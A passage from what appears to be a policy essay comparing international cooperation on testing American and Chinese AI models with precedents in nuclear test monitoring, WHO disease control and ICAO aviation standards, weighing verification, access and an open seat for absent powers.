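| Controlling disease | Early reports and samples | Only after a disease spreads | Warnings and help from other countries |
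| Flying safely | Access to airspace, and proof that aircraft are safe | No | Landing rights abroad |
| Testing China's open-weight models | The published parameters | Yes, after release | Independent findings about flaws |
| Testing China's unreleased models | Access to the model | No | Possibly an easier entry to foreign markets |
| Testing America's unreleased models | Consent from the developer and Washington | No | A second team looking for flaws |

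Nuclear monitoring works without the testing country's consent because an explosion shakes the ground in other countries too. Foreign institutes have nothing comparable to measure when an AI model stays on a company's own computers. A published Chinese model is closer to a seismic signal because anyone can examine it, as the American and British institutes have done.

But even good detection after the fact is less useful for AI than for nuclear testing. A government may decide against a nuclear test if it expects the world to notice. If an institute finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model a month after release, it cannot recall the copies. The developer may not have known about the ability, and then fear of discovery could not have deterred the release.

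The treatment of signatories is a better model. Chinese laboratories could run the Network's harmless reference tests and exchange results without China joining, much as the United States runs monitoring stations without having ratified the treaty. Members would have to decide what to give in return. If they shared everything at once, China would have little reason to go further. For each task, they could instead share results only with laboratories that contributed their own, and publish the general guidance for everyone.

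Specialists can compare a seismic station's record of an explosion with records from neighbouring stations, but if an AI laboratory reports that an unreleased model failed a hacking test, nobody else has a record to compare. The proposals for verifying AI claims therefore matter more here than they would for a seismic network.

The 1966 air agreement could be a model for using the Network's guidance in talks between Washington and Beijing. The two governments could adopt parts of that guidance in their own agreement, perhaps as generally accepted practice, without China having to join or endorse the Network. Logs, version numbers and definitions of an incident would be the easiest parts to adopt.

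ICAO's standards, however, were much more specific than the Network's July guidance. An official could check an aircraft against them and refuse it. The July guidance mostly consists of advice to evaluators to choose suitable settings and record them, and it sets no threshold for danger. The United States and China could both follow it without agreeing on whether a model was safe enough to release. To agree on that, they would first have to write requirements that a model could fail.

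Aeroflot also had a strong reason to pass, because it could not land in New York otherwise. AI models rarely need such permission. People can download a Chinese open-weight model almost anywhere, whether or not its developer has shown an institute any test results. The EU comes closest to controlling access, since its law covers models sold in its market, and government buyers could also demand tests. Chinese companies obtain Common Criteria certificates through Spain, which suggests that testing requirements can work where customers insist on them.

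Airlines and governments on both sides also wanted to avoid crashes. With AI, a government might want an ability that worries its rival. A military or intelligence agency may welcome a model that is good at breaking into foreign networks, and would not want foreign testers to measure that ability. Fear of spying limited the first air routes to three Soviet cities, and it would probably limit AI cooperation similarly.

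A Chinese laboratory and Singapore's institute could jointly test an open-weight model without giving each other access to their systems. This would resemble the old route through Helsinki, where passengers changed planes, and it would have the same limitation, since each side would see only what the other chose to hand over.

The WHO's experience applies more directly to the United States than to China. The Network could keep inviting the American institute to every exercise, send it the plans, and accept its results later if it missed one. This would take little effort, and the institute could return without an embarrassing reversal in Washington. China is not a member, but the members could say in advance what a Chinese institution would need to do to take part. If Beijing changed its policy, the institution would not have to wait for them to create a procedure.

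Keeping a seat open would not give the other members early access to American models. The WHO lost a contributor in 2026, but the Network would lose the government that can stop American companies from sharing the models its members most want to test. None of the three older bodies depended on an absent power in quite this way. ICAO came closest, because nobody could fly over Siberia without Soviet permission. The result was 26 years of separate agreements and one of the world's largest detours.

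The Soviet Union stayed out of the WHO for more than six years, and the United States and China have left the test ban unratified for three decades. Such delays would be especially harmful for AI, because leading models can be out of date within months. A joint test on a published model could be done in weeks, without either government having to settle the question of membership first.
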